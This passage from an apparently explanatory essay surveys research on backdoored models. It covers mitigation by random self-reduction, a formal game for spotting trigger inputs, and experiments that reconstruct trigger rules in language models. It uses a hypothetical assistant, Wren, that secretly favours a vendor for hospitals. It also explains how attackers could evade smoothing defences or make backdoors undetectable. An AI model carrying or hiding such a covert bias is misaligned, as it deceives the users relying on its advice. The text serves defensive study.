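$$h(a,b) = 10 + 2a + 3b,$$

where $a$ is the storage in hundreds of terabytes, $b$ is the contract length in years, and both lie between 0 and 10. The contractor knows that a certain hospital will ask about $(4, 2)$, for which the true price is 24, and has made the model answer 60. The model also gives wrong prices for a few other requests.

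The defender draws a random request $x$, follows the straight line from $(4, 2)$ through $x$, and picks a second random request $x'$ on that line. Because the true price changes steadily along a line, two correct answers are enough to work out the price where the line starts. If $x$ and $x'$ lie at distances $r$ and $r'$ from $(4, 2)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{r' f(x) - r f(x')}{r' - r}.$$

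| First request | Second request | Model's answers | Estimate for (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | (7, 5) | 29 and 39 | 24 |
| (3, 3) | (1, 5) | 25 and 27 | 24 |
| (6, 2) | (8, 2) | 28 and 32 | 24 |
| (4, 4) | (4, 8) | 30 and 90 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 19 and 14 | 24 |

In the fourth row, the defender happened to get another wrong answer, since the true price for $(4, 8)$ is 42. The median of the five estimates is still 24, the correct price. The defender never asked the model about $(4, 2)$ and didn't need to know which answers were wrong.

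The contractor can't prevent this without making the model wrong much more often, which an accuracy check would reveal. Each request, taken by itself, is uniformly random, so a model that is wrong on 1 percent of requests has a 1 percent chance of being wrong on any one of them. The algorithm also discards pairs that lie too close together, because they would magnify small errors. In the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues, bad answers can then spoil at most 32 percent of the remaining pairs, which is too few to corrupt the median.

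Choosing the second request correctly takes some care. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in ten dimensions and the question concerns its centre. Only $(1/2)^{10}$ of the ball, about 0.1 percent, lies within half a radius of the centre. If the defender picked distances evenly along each line, half of the points would land in that small region. An attacker could corrupt all of it at a cost of 0.1 percent in accuracy and spoil three quarters of the pairs. The defender therefore has to draw the distance with density

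$$q(r) = \frac{n\,r^{n-1}}{t^n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $t$ is the length of the line from the query to the edge.

In randomised smoothing, an older defence, the user queries the model on slightly altered versions of the same input and takes the most common answer. The contractor could defeat this by overstating every price within a distance of 0.3 from $(4, 2)$, which would affect only about 0.3 percent of requests. Random self-reduction is harder to defeat because it uses answers from the whole range of inputs.

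The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, $n$, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least roughly one sample per variable. But small errors in the model become much larger errors in the answer. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the truth, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on nearly all inputs. With 1,000 variables and a tolerance of 1,000 dollars, the model must be accurate to within five cents. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within the tolerance. An improved method uses clean samples to remove any systematic bias, provided that the noise in the real data is harmless.

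Goldwasser and colleagues extend the local method to polynomials, where the errors grow much faster. They also build a global mitigator for functions that take yes-or-no inputs and are sums of a few patterns, each with substantial weight. Shallow decision trees are an example. Any accurate model of such a function must contain the same patterns, even if an attacker trained it, so the defender can read the patterns from the suspect model and estimate their weights from clean data.

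### What this does to the expected order

These results show that removing a backdoor can be easier than detecting it. A defender who can only query a model may be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor, yet still be able to neutralise any that it has. The defender doesn't need a trigger, a clean copy of the model or a reason to be suspicious.

But local mitigation is a weaker form of removal than developers want for Wren. The pricing model still outputs 60 for the hospital's request, so anyone who runs it without the mitigator gets the planted price. A global mitigator comes closer to what developers want, because the defender can discard the suspect model afterwards.

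The advantage also disappears when the true function has no structure. If the correct labels were random coin flips, a model's answers on other inputs would not help determine the correct label for the input in question. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in such cases mitigation needs about as much data as learning from scratch. A developer with that much clean data can always retrain from scratch, so whether removal is harder than detection depends partly on the defender's resources.

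The corrected price can also act as a kind of detector. If the model answers 60 and the mitigator answers 24, the defender has good evidence that something is wrong with that request. This doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability, because the defender already had the planted input and only had to check it.

### A suspect input and a suspect model

Asking whether a particular input is a trigger is different from asking whether a model has a backdoor at all. TrojAI's detectors had to answer the question about the model. A monitor on a deployed model only has to answer the one about the input, because an attacker who wants to use the backdoor must supply the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study the question about the input, partly because of the proof that the other one can be unanswerable. They define it as a game:

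1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

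The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker. The defender can read the function's complete description, which for a neural network would include its weights.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could pick both functions after seeing the trigger $x^*$, the honest function could be the more unusual one, and the defender could not tell which was honest.

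With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can achieve is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule says yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one.

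The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, and the defender's strategy is a learning procedure. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh function on them, and checks whether the two agree on the suspect input. The changed inputs are so rare that the sample will probably contain none of them, and if it contains none, the fresh function predicts the honest answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. For a VC dimension of 10 and an $\varepsilon$ of one in 100,000, samples of about 20,000 inputs would give the defender a failure rate of roughly 0.15 percent.

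This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn approximately from random examples. They also construct a class that has an efficient defence but no efficient learning algorithm, which shows that defence can be easier than learning.

Decision trees are a more natural example of this. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf with the answer, and a uniformly random input reaches any given leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the honest tree and one at depth $k^*$ in the backdoored tree. The two trees then disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is at least $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, at least one of the depths must be 20 or more.

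The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches depth 20. False alarms are rare, because in an honest tree with 1,000 leaves at most $1000/2^{20}$ of random inputs, about 0.1 percent, reach that depth. The defender misses a trigger only if it reaches a deep leaf in the honest tree rather than the backdoored one, which is equally unlikely because the trigger was chosen at random. The test requires only one run of the tree and no learning.

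Richer classes are much harder to defend. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defence. An attacker can scramble the function so thoroughly that even a defender who has its full description and the trigger can hardly do better than guess. So it can also be infeasible to tell whether a given input is a trigger.

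These proofs can't be combined with those of Goldwasser and colleagues into a single ranking, because the attacker controls different things in each. In the mitigation work, the true function comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input to corrupt. In the game, the attacker chooses the function and the input is drawn at random. Whoever tampered with Wren chose hospitals deliberately, which the game doesn't allow. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for their own motivating case, a model that learns to behave well only during training, because that model's trigger isn't chosen at random either.

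### Learning the trigger rule from examples

A defender who has found some triggers may next need to learn the rule behind them. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this need not be harder than installing the backdoor was, provided the rule reached the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. In that case, the attacker's training run must have learned the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the run and learn it too.

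Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the models had to print a fixed reply whenever the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers each, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. A second rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, was too hard for the defender to learn, but also too hard for the attacker to install. Accuracy stayed at about 50 percent for both sides, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

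We learn little from this result about how the defender gets the examples. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. These examples were enough when the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together, but with ten strings, most runs failed. For Wren, an investigator would need many conversations reliably labelled for whether the hospital bias was active. A subtly biased comparison is much harder to label than a fixed reply.

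Kaneko treats reconstruction as separate from detecting a backdoor, eliciting a single trigger and removing the behaviour. The proof therefore supports only the step from a large collection of known triggers to the rule that connects them. It doesn't apply to attackers who edit the weights directly, as in some of the undetectable constructions.

### Why language models are different

Unlike a pricing model, which has one correct answer for each request, Wren has many acceptable answers when asked to compare Veltrano with Dunmere. No formula determines its answer for a hospital from its answers for schools and banks. Without a true function to recover, neither the definition of loss nor the promise to correct the answer has a clear meaning.

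A random self-reduction for Wren would need a set of related requests that each look like ordinary traffic and together determine the right answer for the hospital. A defender might partly achieve this by asking for the same comparison on behalf of randomly chosen customers and combining the answers. This would remove the bias if the right recommendation were the same for every type of customer, but hospitals may have special legal or technical needs, which the combined answer would leave out. The method would also fail if the loyalty were active for most customers, because the related answers would share the bias. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. The experiments that planted known triggers and trained them out did weaken unknown ones in real language models, but without the guarantee that a random self-reduction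 would provide.

The closest theoretical work on tasks with many valid answers concerns malicious inputs to honestly trained models. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a formal comparison of detecting and mitigating such inputs. The current version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss), constructs a generative task on which a defender can succeed by computing more after seeing the input. No fixed model that the defender could train with the same budget and publish in advance would be as robust.

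If something similar held for backdoors, correcting each answer on demand could work where a one-off repair of the weights fails. That would favour local mitigation over the permanent removal developers usually want. But the constructed task depends on elaborate cryptography and does not resemble ordinary conversation, so it shows only that a gap between the two approaches is possible.

None of these papers defines a task that corresponds to attribution. Their definitions cover whether a model is right or wrong on an input, but not who gains or loses from its errors. In the tax example, a tax office with a mitigator could compare the original and corrected verdicts on every return and list the disagreements. But a model that is 90 percent accurate makes about 100,000 mistakes on a million returns, so the people on the secret list would be mixed in with everyone the model had misjudged by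 accident. Even a perfect list of favoured taxpayers might not include the principal, because in one version of the example the seller profits by charging tax evaders for the service.
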